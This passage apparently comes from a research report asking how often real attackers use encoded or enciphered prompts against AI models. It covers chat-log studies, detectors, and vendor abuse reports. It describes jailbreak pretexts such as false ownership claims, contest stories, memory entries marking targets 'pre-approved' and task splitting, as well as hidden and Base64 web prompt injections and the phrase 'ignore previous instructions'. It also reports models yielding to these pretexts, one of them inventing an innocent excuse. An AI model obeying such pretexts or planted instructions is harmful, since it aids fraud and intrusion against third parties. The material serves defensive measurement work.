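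The ranking also reflects what WildChat's users wanted. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) examined English prompts of at least 20 words in WildChat-4.8M and found that 10.8% asked for stories. Of those, 43.5% were sexually explicit, compared with 8.5% of prompts in WildChat generally. For someone who wants an erotic story, a fictitious scenario is both the request itself and a way around the rules, so they have little reason to ask for it in Base64. Requests for dangerous technical information may look quite different, but these logs contain too few of them to change the ranking.

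### What the filters left out

Jiang and colleagues found jailbreaks by reducing two huge logs to a set small enough to read. Each step was sensible but was also likely to remove encoded attacks in particular.

The sample included only conversations with a single exchange, so it excluded users who asked plainly, were refused, and then tried again in another form in the same chat. One would expect people to start using encodings this way. WildChat's conversations average 2.6 turns, so some could have included second attempts. Users who opened a new chat for each attempt would still have been included.

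If the moderation tool couldn't decode an encoded attack, it could catch the attack only when the model replied in plain language. Jiang and colleagues included conversations with a flagged reply because they knew the tool sometimes failed to flag the prompt, which would have kept some encoded requests in their data.

The requirement that Tulu2-7B give a harmful answer probably excluded the most encoded attacks. It was meant to remove prompts that contained no real attack. However, in the test by Wei and colleagues, even GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much more capable model than Tulu2-7B, mostly failed to understand Base64. A Base64 prompt that worked on GPT-4 in WildChat would therefore have produced nonsense from Tulu2-7B and been excluded.

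Each step removes a share of the attacks left by the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the two logs contained 1,000 encoded attacks. If half were in single exchanges, 500 would remain. If the moderation tool flagged a fifth of those because the reply was in plain language, 100 would remain, and if Tulu2-7B understood and answered 2% of them, two would remain. A random sample of 200 from the 16,854 prompts would have about one chance in 40 of including either. The researchers could therefore have read their 200 prompts without missing anything and still found no encoded attacks, even though the logs contained 1,000.

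Other ways of searching have similar gaps. Jin and colleagues' software helps an analyst find jailbreaks by starting from conversations with malicious replies and comparing the prompts with 666 known examples. It can display long conversations, which removes one of the problems. But a request in an unusual cipher does not resemble a known role-play, and if the reply is also in cipher, the analyst may never see the conversation.

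### Comparing complexity across two million conversations

Creo and colleagues measured the complexity of the text instead of using lists of tactics. Their finding that jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary chat is one of the main pieces of evidence for the observed-use view, so what they counted as a jailbreak matters.

Researchers combined six public datasets containing 2,224,629 conversations. About 90% of these came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and the rest included transcripts from two public red-teaming events at the DEF CON hacker convention. A program scored the toxicity of each message from 0 to 1. The researchers counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's side and the model's side passed 0.5 (36,288 conversations), and as an unsuccessful jailbreak if only the user's side did (73,941). They classed the remaining 2,114,400 as normal. They then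 sampled 103,981 conversations, spread as evenly as possible across the datasets and the three groups, and compared the groups on measures such as length, variety of vocabulary, readability, and how much a program could compress the text.

Their main statistic was Cliff's delta. For a randomly chosen message *X* from one group and *Y* from another, it is

δ = P(*X* > *Y*) − P(*X* < *Y*)

so it runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that neither group tends to score higher. Over 36 comparisons the mean was 0.016. If there are no ties, a delta of that size means that the message from the first group scores higher 50.8% of the time. A mean near zero could hide large positive and negative values that cancel out, but here the individual values were small too. Only three passed 0.15, the level below which Creo and colleagues call a difference negligible. Successful jailbreaks were somewhat longer than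 normal messages (0.20), with a less varied vocabulary (−0.18) and a lower score for compression (−0.16).

This is good evidence about the typical toxic message but very weak evidence about encodings, because the definition would misclassify most encoded attacks. A scorer that looks for abusive or sexual language will probably give a line of Base64 a low score. The user's side then counts as harmless, and the whole conversation counts as normal even if the model gave a toxic reply in plain English. The definition also includes people who swear at the model without trying to get past its safeguards, and it excludes politely worded requests for dangerous help. Creo and colleagues chose it deliberately because intent is hard to judge from a transcript.

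Even with perfect labels, comparing whole groups would not reveal a rare method. If a share ε of jailbreaks were in Base64, every one of them scored higher on some measure than every normal message, and the other jailbreaks did not differ from normal messages, Cliff's delta would equal ε. Base64 could therefore make up as much as 15% of jailbreaks before the difference stopped being negligible by the study's standard.

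The same problem affects the study's comparison over time. In WildChat, the toxicity of the models' replies fell in June 2023, probably because OpenAI had updated the models, while users' messages did not become more complex. This does not show that blocked users avoided cleverer methods, because a user who switched from a plain request to an encoded one would no longer have been in the jailbreak group.

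### How much a count of zero would show

No study appears to have published a direct count of encoded or enciphered prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, either version of WildChat, or any other public chat log. The claim that such attacks are rare in ordinary chat therefore rests on their absence from studies designed to measure other things.

If a random sample of *n* contains no cases of some feature, one can say with 95% confidence that the feature's true rate in the population is below 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

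For the 200 prompts that Jiang and colleagues read by hand, the upper limit is 3/200, or 1.5%. Up to about 250 of their 16,854 prompts could therefore have been in cipher, and the sample could still plausibly have contained none. For the 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, the limit is just under 4% if they are treated as a random sample, which is a generous assumption. Both limits are shares of jailbreaks, which are a small share of all prompts, and neither covers attacks that filters removed before the researchers sampled.

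A search of a million random prompts that found no encoded attacks would be far more informative, because it would put the upper limit on their rate at three per million. At that rate, a service that received 100 million prompts a day would still get 300 encoded attacks daily. Whether that number is negligible depends on how much harm a single attack could do.

The rule assumes that the search would recognise every case. If it recognises only half, the limit doubles to six per million. The rule also assumes that the prompts are independent, which is far from true in real logs because one person can send many of them. A hundred messages from one person give only one chance to find someone who uses ciphers.

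Automated and repeated prompts can badly distort counts from public logs such as WildChat-4.8M. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations late in the collection period, attributes them largely to non-conversational activity, and excludes all data from September 2024 onward. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) started with 1,016,665 English conversations from the same log and kept 247,830 after filtering for repeated wording. If one script had sent the same Base64 string 50,000 times, those prompts would make up about 1% of the log, but would be a single case when counted by distinct prompt or by user.

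The ordinary public release of WildChat-4.8M omits 1.54 million conversations labelled toxic, about a third of the total. This filter would probably remove an encoded request that got a recognizably harmful answer, but it might miss one whose answer was also encoded. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* found many explicit and toxic prompts in the part of WildChat labelled non-toxic, so the labels are unreliable even for ordinary text. Researchers would need the full log to count encoded attacks.

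### Finding encoded text without drowning in false alarms

Software can detect encoded text fairly easily. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) propose a method that uses the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens before the model processes it. A tokenizer's vocabulary consists of strings that were frequent in its training text, so common English words are usually one token each. Enciphered text contains few of these strings, so the tokenizer splits it into shorter pieces. In one of their examples, GPT-4o's tokenizer split a 613-character passage into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar shift, the same passage took 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The method flags text whose average number of characters per token falls below a threshold, which was 2.92 for this tokenizer.

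To test the detector, the researchers took about 20,000 English prompts from seven public collections and made five altered copies of each: in Base64, in binary digits, with a Caesar shift, with the text reversed, and with digits in place of letters. The detector distinguished plain prompts from altered ones with an overall accuracy of 99.7% to 99.9%, depending on the tokenizer. It worked on texts as short as three tokens. It can also find an encoded passage inside a normal message when applied to a small window that moves along the text. At first it misclassified Chinese and Arabic because they also produce few characters per token, so the researchers added a second tokenizer to recognise them.

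The data for a first search may already exist. Creo and colleagues measured tokens per byte, which for English text is roughly the inverse of characters per token. They compared averages across groups, but looking at the extreme values in both normal and toxic conversations would produce a list of possible attacks to check.

The list of flagged prompts might be very long. In the *Broken-Token* test, five sixths of the prompts were altered, but hardly any would be in real traffic, so the rate at which the detector flags innocent text matters most. Zychlinski and Kainan don't report this rate separately, but their results allow a rough estimate. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, accuracy was 99.6% for Base64, binary, the Caesar shift and digit substitution, and each of these tests used the same plain prompts. Identical scores for such different alterations suggest that most of the errors were plain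 prompts wrongly flagged. An error rate of 0.4% on some 40,000 prompts is about 160 errors, which would be 0.8% of the roughly 20,000 plain ones. At that rate, a million ordinary prompts would produce about 8,000 false alarms.

A much better detector would still struggle if the attacks were rare. Let *p* be the true rate of encoded attacks, *s* the detector's sensitivity (the share of attacks it catches) and *f* its false-alarm rate (the share of other prompts it flags). The share of its alarms that are correct is

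*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose one prompt in 100,000 is an encoded attack, and a detector catches 90% of these attacks but also flags one in every 10,000 other prompts. In a million prompts, it would catch nine of the ten attacks and wrongly flag about 100 other prompts. Only nine of the 109 flagged prompts, or 8%, would be attacks. A researcher who counted every flagged prompt as an attack would report about eleven times the true number.

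Subtracting the expected false alarms doesn't fully solve the problem, because the estimate requires a very precise value of *f*. If the researcher believes that *f* is 0.9 per 10,000 instead of one, the estimate from the same 109 alarms is about 21 attacks, and at 1.1 per 10,000 it is zero.

Harmless uses of Base64 make such a low false-alarm rate hard to achieve. Programmers use Base64 to put images into web pages, send files by email, and store keys and certificates, and they paste these into a chat when something goes wrong. Someone might ask why a program fails to decode "bWFrZSB0ZWE=", the encoded form of "make tea" from the start of this account. Flagging this string is a false alarm because Base64 alone is not evidence of an attack, and a detector that recognised Base64 more accurately would still flag it.

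Conversations containing code are common in public chat logs. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found formatted code blocks in 90,290 of WildChat's 1,039,785 conversations, or 8.7%. If 1% of those (an invented figure) contained harmless Base64, and one in every 100,000 WildChat conversations contained an attack, there would be about 900 harmless cases and ten attacks. Other harmless text can also look encoded, including passwords, long web addresses and the random identifiers in error messages. Short strings are even easier to mistake for encoded text. The English word "make" is valid Base64 because it consists of four characters from the Base64 alphabet.

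A search program could deal with much of this by decoding whatever it finds. It could discard images and random keys, and pass readable text to a filter that checks it for harmful content like any other message. A person could then read what remains, which is practical when the list is short, as with the 109 alarms above. The reader would still need some judgement, because a user may send a harmless question in Morse code just to see whether the model can answer it, and a security analyst may paste an encoded command from a real attack to find out what it does.

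Counting the attacks that the search misses is harder. A program can decode Base64, Morse and the 25 Caesar shifts by trying them all. It may fail on a cipher that the user invented, unless it also reads the explanation in the prompt or the model's reply. To estimate what share of attacks the search catches for known methods, researchers could plant encoded test messages in a copy of the log and check how many it finds. They would still not know how many attacks it misses that use methods nobody thought to plant.

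## How malicious users get past refusals

Anyone searching ordinary chats for attacks must find a few among many harmless messages, with tools that may not detect a cipher. Researchers can instead start with people who are clearly engaged in crime and read everything they sent to a model. A cipher would be hard to miss in such a record, because the plain messages around it would show what the sender wanted.

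### Logs from attackers' own machines

Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, published a study of hackers' prompts to AI coding assistants in August 2026. Assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave prompt logs on the computers that run them. Some hackers accidentally exposed their logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, and the Cisco researchers collected them. The researchers report that they "did not encounter any sophisticated encoding". Most of the time, the user claimed to have permission and the model complied.

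Users most often claimed that they owned the equipment or network. In one case, a bulk mailer with tens of millions of records was sending test emails to old addresses to find out which still worked. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up, and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The mailer replied that about 50 million people had once been members of the mailer's website. The model then withdrew its objection and made up an innocent reason why the lists were named after other businesses.

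Other users described their work as a bug bounty or as a capture-the-flag contest, in which players practise hacking on systems set up for the purpose. A Chinese-speaking operator claimed to be in such a contest while breaking into live surveillance-camera services, and the assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions over two long sessions. A Russian-speaking fraudster falsely wrote into the assistant's memory that all targets were "pre-approved", so the claim applied to every later session.

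The developers of Hephaestus, a toolkit for automated break-ins, divided each operation among more than a dozen AI agents and 15 written playbooks. No agent had the whole plan, and the instructions used neutral verbs in place of obviously hostile ones. Cisco Talos found little or no sign that any model had refused. Neutral wording is a kind of disguise. Unlike a cipher, it leaves every word readable to a filter, but the filter lacks the context that would make the words suspicious.

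These methods did not always work. When an apparent novice asked for tests on a company's systems, the model often required proof of authorisation, though repeating the words "bug bounty" sometimes changed the result. Another user, who claimed to be testing a home network's defences, got a working tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model began to object only when the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions.

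The study is the most direct evidence so far for the observed-use view, but nobody can calculate a rate from it, because Cisco Talos calls the collection "significant" without saying how many logs or users it contains. By the rule of three, finding no ciphers among 30 randomly chosen users would be consistent with a true rate as high as 10%, while finding none among 3,000 would lower that limit to 0.1%. The users were also not randomly chosen. All of them had carelessly exposed their files, and people who disguise their prompts may also be more careful about securing their servers. Nearly all the cases involve hacking, spam or online fraud, so they are weak evidence about people who ask chatbots about weapons.

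The word "sophisticated" also leaves some doubt, because Base64 is not sophisticated and the researchers could have seen a little of it without mentioning it. But it is not among the methods they list as successful, and they would have had good reason to include it if it had been common.

### What the AI companies report

AI companies publish accounts of the abuse they detect on their services. These accounts cover more kinds of crime than the recovered logs, but the companies choose which cases to describe. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. The cases include propaganda, state surveillance, weapons development and biological research as well as hacking.

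The pretexts in Google's reports closely resemble those in the recovered logs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a user with links to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised system. Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The user then said the task was part of a capture-the-flag contest and got useful help. Google says the user kept using this pretext for several weeks. An Iranian group posed as a student finishing a university project or as the author of a security paper.

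Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that malicious users often give the model a role as a pretext. For example, a user tells Gemini that it is a senior security auditor and then asks it to look for flaws in a router's software. The group also analysed PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends Gemini a fixed prompt to operate the victim's phone. The prompt gives the model a harmless persona to get past its safety filters. The developer chose a persona even though a program could encode its prompts with no effort from the criminal.

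Anthropic's cases also include role play. Users linked to Chinese security agencies told Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. A group in Yemen developing guided rockets hid what its software was for and split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. Anthropic describes no case in which a user obtained a harmful answer using a cipher or an encoding.

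The most useful cases are those in which a model refused and the investigators could see what the user did next:

| Source | What the model refused or blocked | What the user did next |
|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Finding weaknesses in a compromised system | Called the task a contest |
| Cisco Talos | Looking for flaws in an app on Telegram | Moved to a model without safeguards |
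| Anthropic | Nine in ten openly malicious requests from a malware developer | Split the project into ordinary web-development tasks |
| Anthropic | Naming real people as militants in propaganda | Attributed the claims to anonymous sources |
| Anthropic | Parts of a fabricated dossier on a politician | Negotiated milder wording |
| Anthropic | A grant application for making a virus more dangerous | Routed such requests to a competitor's model |

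In all six cases the user changed the story, the size of the task, the wording or the model. None encoded the request or translated it. The companies picked these cases for other reasons, so even several more like them would not settle whether such attacks occur in real use. But they do show users trying to get past a refusal, which is when one would expect a cipher to appear.

The malware developer's case also shows why a user might split a malicious request into fragments. Claude refused 90% of the openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently on the fragments. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the fragments, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

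OpenAI's evidence is mostly about which models malicious users choose. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a growing number of them appeared to use several models, and the company's 2026 report again found people using different models at different stages of an operation. ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). A user who is refused can take the request to another company, and the first company will have no record of what they try there.

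### Encoding as the thing requested

Malicious users commonly use Base64 to disguise files or code, rather than to get past refusals. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking-related abuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It sorts their activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. About 65% of the accounts (some 538) had used AI to disguise files or code, with methods that included Base64 and XOR, a simple way of scrambling data with a key.

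This disguise is meant to hide malware from antivirus software. Users can request it in plain English, and the encoded text is part of what they are asking for. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many users encoded their requests to get past Claude's safety training. As in ordinary chat, a search for Base64 could return many results that aren't jailbreaks, and possibly none that are.

### Criminals who work in their own language

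Many malicious users write in languages other than English without attempting a translation attack. Most appear to be using the language they normally write in. The people in the recovered logs worked in Turkish, Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI has also dealt with Russian-language and Korean-language groups.

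Writing in Portuguese did not reliably prevent refusals. In one set of 64 sessions, the model refused to produce a Portuguese web form for stealing passwords, and it would not run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation. In other sessions, it proceeded with password attacks once the user briefly claimed to own the site. The false claim seems to have mattered more than the language, although Cisco Talos did not test the two separately. Models are also trained on plenty of Portuguese text, so the case is weak evidence about low-resource languages such as isiZulu or Hmong.

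Malicious users sometimes choose a language because their victims speak it. Someone in rural Bangladesh ran a program that had Claude invent batches of Bengali news stories intended for Bengali-speaking villagers. In another operation, someone who worked in Chinese and couldn't speak Arabic had Claude write messages in Syrian dialect and translate the replies, to try to recruit informants. A count of malicious prompts that mention translation would include both cases, even though these users wanted the translation itself and not a way past refusals.

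In a translation attack, a user would ask in a familiar language, be refused, repeat the request in a language they did not otherwise use, and then have the answer translated back. Neither Cisco Talos nor Anthropic describes anyone doing this to obtain a harmful answer.

In a related case, several Chinese AI companies have been collecting Claude's answers in bulk to train their own models, a practice known as distillation. They particularly want the reasoning Claude works through before it answers, which Anthropic tries to keep from them. One company obtained it by telling Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into various languages. This was a real use of translation to defeat a safeguard, but the translation was a pretext for making the model reveal hidden text. The attack did not depend on poor safety training in those languages.

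### Base64 in attacks on business chatbots

The main evidence on the other side comes from Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI applications. *The State of Attacks on GenAI* (Sarig, 2024) summarises the company's data from more than 2,000 applications in ordinary commercial use and lists Base64 encoding among the three leading jailbreak techniques. The other two are telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and pressing it with forceful demands, known as the "strong arm" approach. According to SC Media's *LLM attacks take just 42 seconds on average, 20% of jailbreaks succeed*, Base64 came third and the company's report included real examples.

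This is direct evidence that people outside research have used Base64 against working products. How often they did so is unclear, because the published summary ranks the techniques without giving their shares. If each attempt was counted under only one technique, third place could mean up to a third of all attempts, or only 1% if the first two techniques made up nearly all the rest. Either figure would be a share of attacks, not of all messages.

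As in public chat logs, counting attempts may also exaggerate how many people are involved. Sarig notes that attackers often try dozens of times and sometimes use tools that generate many variations of an attack. A person using such a tool might be a thief, a curious customer or a security tester hired by the business. Pillar Security also has a commercial interest in making attacks look common and varied, which is a reason to be cautious about the ranking but not to dismiss the examples.

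Most of the applications were customer-facing chatbots rather than coding assistants. Customer-support chatbots made up 57.6%, and bots for personalised customer interactions another 17.3%. SC Media reports that customer service drew 25% of the attacks, more than any other use. The attackers mainly wanted private data or the hidden instructions that a business gives its chatbot. They were often trying to get past a content filter in front of the model. A filter that cannot decode Base64 will let the encoded text through, even if the model behind it is very well trained for safety.

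That difference probably explains much of the disagreement between the sources. A person can plausibly ask a coding assistant to test a server because security professionals do this every day, and a false claim of ownership makes the request look like theirs. A shopper has no similarly plausible reason to see a chatbot's hidden instructions. The sources also differ in date. Pillar Security's data are from 2024, and developers have since had two years to train models and filters on a method that was already well known.

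### Do attackers use the cheapest method?

On the observed-use view, the time each method takes to succeed explains these patterns. If each attempt takes time *t* and succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the expected time to the first success is *t*/*p*. If a false claim of ownership takes a minute and works half the time, the attacker can expect to succeed in two minutes. In the red-team study of Opus 4.8 mentioned earlier, fixed obfuscation worked in 0.17% of attempts. At a minute per attempt, the expected time to success is 588 minutes, or nearly ten hours. The comparison is rough, since the 50% is invented and the study used its own set of harmful requests, but the gap is large enough to remain even if the estimates are well off.

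Encoding is also poorly suited to long projects. A coding assistant reads files, runs commands and receives error messages, nearly all in plain text. Encoding the first request would not hide stolen passwords that turned up in the tenth file. A false statement in the assistant's memory, by contrast, applies to the whole project and takes a minute to write. Encoding's disadvantage doesn't apply to a single forbidden question with a single answer, so a shortage of ciphers in coding logs is weaker evidence that they are rare in chat.

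What users did after a refusal fits the explanation fairly well. The contest player kept using the story that had worked. The developer of the virologists' platform went further and wrote a test that failed if any sensitive prompt reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Users can also buy a tool. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a growing underground market in AI services for crime, many of them sold by subscription.

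Some attackers keep arguing with a model that refuses when switching to another would take less effort. The user who eventually moved to a model without safeguards spent a long time arguing first, and the owner of the hijacked televisions also kept arguing. Attackers seem to use the easiest method they know about and to be slow to look for others. If so, a well-publicised encoding that worked could spread quickly, even though few people use one now.

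The theory also has to account for attackers who can easily make thousands of attempts. One of the companies engaged in distillation sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Anthropic attributes more than 3.4 million exchanges to another such campaign, by the Chinese developer Zhipu. Adding 12,000 trials to a campaign of that size would increase the number of exchanges by about 0.35%. An organisation that expects to use a method millions of times can therefore justify searching for an obscure one, as supporters of the worst-case view would predict.

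The claim that attackers choose the easiest method is hard to test, partly because it can fit almost any result. Whether attackers lie or use Base64, the method they chose can be called the easiest. A proper test would compare the success rate and effort of each method on the same model with the same requests, and would also need a record of which method attackers chose. The abuse reports provide only the choices, and only for some attackers.

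### Attempts that nobody detected

An AI company can report only the abuse it finds. Suppose that 1,000 accounts are malicious and 50 of them always write in cipher. If the company detects 4% of those 50 accounts and 40% of the rest, it will catch two that use cipher and 380 that don't. Cipher users will then make up about 0.5% of the cases it knows about, although their true share is 5%. A report on a few dozen of those cases would probably include no cipher users.

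The bias is unlikely to be that strong for people who use a cipher only occasionally. Investigators often begin with a tip, a payment record or a suspicious network address, and can then read the account's history. Someone who made 20 plain requests and one in Base64 could be caught because of the plain ones. Users who disguise every request and also hide their identity are the most likely to escape detection.

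Anthropic describes about 40 operations and mentions no ciphers. Even if the operations were a random sample, that would be compatible with a true rate of about 7%. Anthropic prefers novel cases, and an elaborate cipher would have been an obvious one to include, so the absence is somewhat stronger evidence that ciphers are rare. But companies have good reason not to publish techniques that still work, and Anthropic says it has released only a small sample of those used in distillation.

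The recovered logs do not depend on an AI company's detectors, so their agreement with the companies' reports is independent evidence. The logs miss users who are careful with their files, though companies can catch those users if they make a mistake elsewhere. Someone who is both careful with their files and hard for a company to detect would be absent from both sources. State agencies and well-funded criminals are the most likely to fit that description, though several of them appear in the reports.

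Some gaps in the evidence arise regardless of users' skill. The virologists' platform reached Claude through a service that retains no data, so investigators had little content to read. After the company banned the accounts in May 2026, the operator was back within days, and its customers kept using services of the same type. People who run a model without safeguards on their own computers leave no record with any company. Their harmful use of AI goes unseen, but it wouldn't include cipher attacks because they have no refusals to get past.

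## Encoded instructions aimed at AI agents

The hackers and fraudsters described so far typed their own requests, so their chat logs show what they tried. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file for someone else's agent to read, so the attempt may leave no such record.

The planted text belongs in the count because it reaches the model together with the user's request. *PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) divides a model's input into the developer's instructions, the user's message, and data such as retrieved pages and tool output. The model should obey the developer and the user and treat the data only as material to work on. But everything arrives as text, and models don't reliably keep the parts separate. When an agent reads 50 pages to answer a one-line question, almost all of its input comes from third parties.

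These instructions need not ask for anything a model would normally refuse. A company may want its agent to approve an advertisement, and a customer may want theirs to send a payment, but the agent shouldn't do either on a third party's instructions. Damianakis and Psounis therefore distinguish injections, which override the developer's or user's instructions, from jailbreaks, which attack the model's safety training. An encoded injection could succeed against a model that refuses every harmful request in Base64, so a successful injection is not in itself evidence of mismatched generalization.

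### What an attacker gains from encoding

In a chat, an attacker mainly has to get past the model's refusal. An attacker who puts instructions on a web page also has to get them past people who might report them, such as visitors or moderators, and past security scanners that look for phrases like "ignore previous instructions". Encoding the instructions in Base64 can hide them from both.

On the other hand, the attacker can't explain the cipher again if the model misunderstands, and often can't see what the model did. The attack also works only if the agent decodes a string that has nothing to do with its task and then obeys the instructions in it.

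Planted instructions must also get past people and scanners, so the earlier formula for an attack's success, *r* × *c* (the share understood times the share of those obeyed), becomes *q* × *r* × *c*, where *q* is the share that get past. As an invented example, suppose a model understands every plain instruction, decodes half of those in Base64, and obeys 4% of whatever it understands. If nothing scans the page, plain text works 4% of the time and Base64 works 2% of the time. If a scanner stops nine in ten plain instructions and no encoded ones, plain text works 0.4% of the time and Base64 still works 2% of the time, five times as often. How much an attacker gains by encoding therefore depends on how well defenders scan for plain text.

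### Hiding text and encoding it

Much of what security reports call obfuscation is plain English hidden from human readers. An attacker can print white text on a white background, shrink it until it is invisible, or put it in a part of the page's source code that browsers don't display. A model that reads the source can read the text without decoding it. Damianakis and Psounis classify hiding text as a way of delivering an instruction, separate from how the attacker words it.

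Browsers decode some kinds of encoded text. A web author can write the letter m as its character number, 109, with some punctuation around it, and every browser will display an m. A page can also contain Base64 and a small program that decodes it when the page loads. Such encoding may fool a scanner that inspects only the source code, but if the agent reads the page as the browser displays it, the model receives plain English.

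| How "make tea" appears on the page | What has to decode it | What it may get past |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, white on white | Nothing | Human visitors |
| Base64 with a program that decodes it | The browser | Scanners that read only the source code |
| Base64 alone | The model | Human readers and scanners that don't decode |

Base64 instructions resemble the 2023 experiments only when the model itself has to decode them. The same page can belong in different rows for different agents, because an agent that reads the source code instead of the displayed page receives Base64 that the browser would otherwise have decoded.

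### Searches of the web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, made the most careful count so far. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They then checked the matches, partly by hand, to remove tutorials and news articles about injections. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

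Most of these injections were not attacks in the usual sense, since site operators had placed 81% of them on their own sites. The researchers added 3,312 from two search services for internet-connected machines, using the additions to study content but not prevalence. They sorted all 15,387 injections by purpose, and some had more than one. The largest group, with 8,894, was meant to disrupt the AI system, often by making it produce random numbers or nonsense. There were 4,093 meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, 3,096 meant to expose automated visitors, and only 13 meant to extract secrets.

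Of the 15,387 injections, 13,483 (88%) were hidden from visitors, and more than half were in headers, which are data that a server sends along with a page. But the study can't show how many also used encodings, because the researchers searched for English phrases in plain text, and "ignore previous instructions" no longer matches once it is in Base64. They acknowledge that they may have missed obfuscated and non-English injections. Their eight categories of technique, such as role play and replacing the model's task (which 99% of the injections attempted), do not include encoding.

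People who wrote injections in plain text had little reason to encode them, since thousands of these injections stayed online for a year. In the study, researchers looked up earlier copies of the 9,676 pages in the Internet Archive. An injection was already present in 93% of the copies from three months before, 77% from six months before, and 66% from a year before. These percentages exclude injections removed before October 2025, so they exaggerate how long a typical one lasts. When the researchers reopened pages in January 2026, 34% of the injections they had found in ordinary page elements were gone, though some had been in job advertisements and other listings that expire anyway.

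The low success rate of these injections might give attackers a better reason to encode them. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, asking each model to summarize the page in four different formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was 3.9% when the researchers had stripped the page down to plain text, which removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. The commercial models followed it in five of 800 runs. Encoding would not have solved the problem in this test, because no scanner was blocking the instructions. In most runs, the models either read the instruction and carried on with the summary or failed because the page was too long. An agent that can do more than write summaries might behave differently.

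Google searched several editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages, for common phrases such as "if you are an AI". Its Gemini model judged whether each match was out of place, and people then checked the results. Google found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, instructions to keep AI systems away, and a few attempts to steal data or delete files, most of them unsophisticated. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the number of injections or the share that were encoded.

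The security company Forcepoint ran its own search and found much the same, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Neither company saw evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint thought identical wording on several sites pointed to organised tools. Forcepoint's search also began with plain phrases, so all three searches could have missed the same encoded injections. Their agreement therefore adds little evidence that such injections are rare. A better search would decode any Base64 on a page and look for the usual phrases in the result.

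### How attackers word their instructions

Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published figures in March 2026 that do allow for encoding. It examined injections that the company had detected on the web and sorted them by the method used to get past a model's safeguards:

| Method | Share |
|---|---|
| Social engineering, such as false authority or urgency | 85.2% |
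| Inserting computer syntax to break out of the surrounding data | 7.0% |
| Repeating the instruction in several languages | 2.1% |
| Splitting the instruction into pieces | 1.8% |
| Garbled text | 1.8% |
| Everything else | about 2% |

Unit 42 describes encoding as one of the methods but doesn't report a separate share for it. Encoding must fall within the last 2%, together with invisible characters and letters from other alphabets. If the categories don't overlap, at most about one detection in 50 used an encoding. Unit 42 doesn't give the total number of detections, so that maximum could be two cases out of 100 or 200 out of 10,000. It also doesn't explain how its detectors would recognise an encoded instruction, and the total would exclude any they missed.

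These percentages are shares of detected injections and don't measure how many web pages contain one. Visible plain text accounts for 37.8% of the delivery methods in Unit 42's collection, whereas only 236 of the 15,387 injections collected by Khodayari and colleagues were visible. The two studies' search methods evidently find different kinds of injections, so neither collection should be taken to represent the whole web.

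Unit 42 does document one clear case of a fraudster using encoding. In December 2025 it reported a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve it. Some were plain text hidden from visitors. Others used Base64, numeric character codes, or one encoding inside another, and some repeated the instruction in French, Chinese, Russian and Hebrew. In one case the browser decoded the Base64 after a delay, presumably once a scanner had finished. Elsewhere the page left Base64 in its source code for the model to decode.

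This fraudster could use both plain text and encoding on the same page. In a chat, each attempt takes time and may alert the company, but adding a 24th version to a web page takes almost no effort. Encodings could therefore become common on malicious pages even if attackers don't find them especially effective. Whether a study counts pages or attempts also matters more than it does in chat. If six of the 24 attempts used an encoding (six is an invented number), counting by page would give one encoded attack out of one, while counting by attempt would give six out of 24. Unit 42 found more than one injection on about a quarter of its pages, but doesn't explain how it counted them in its percentages.

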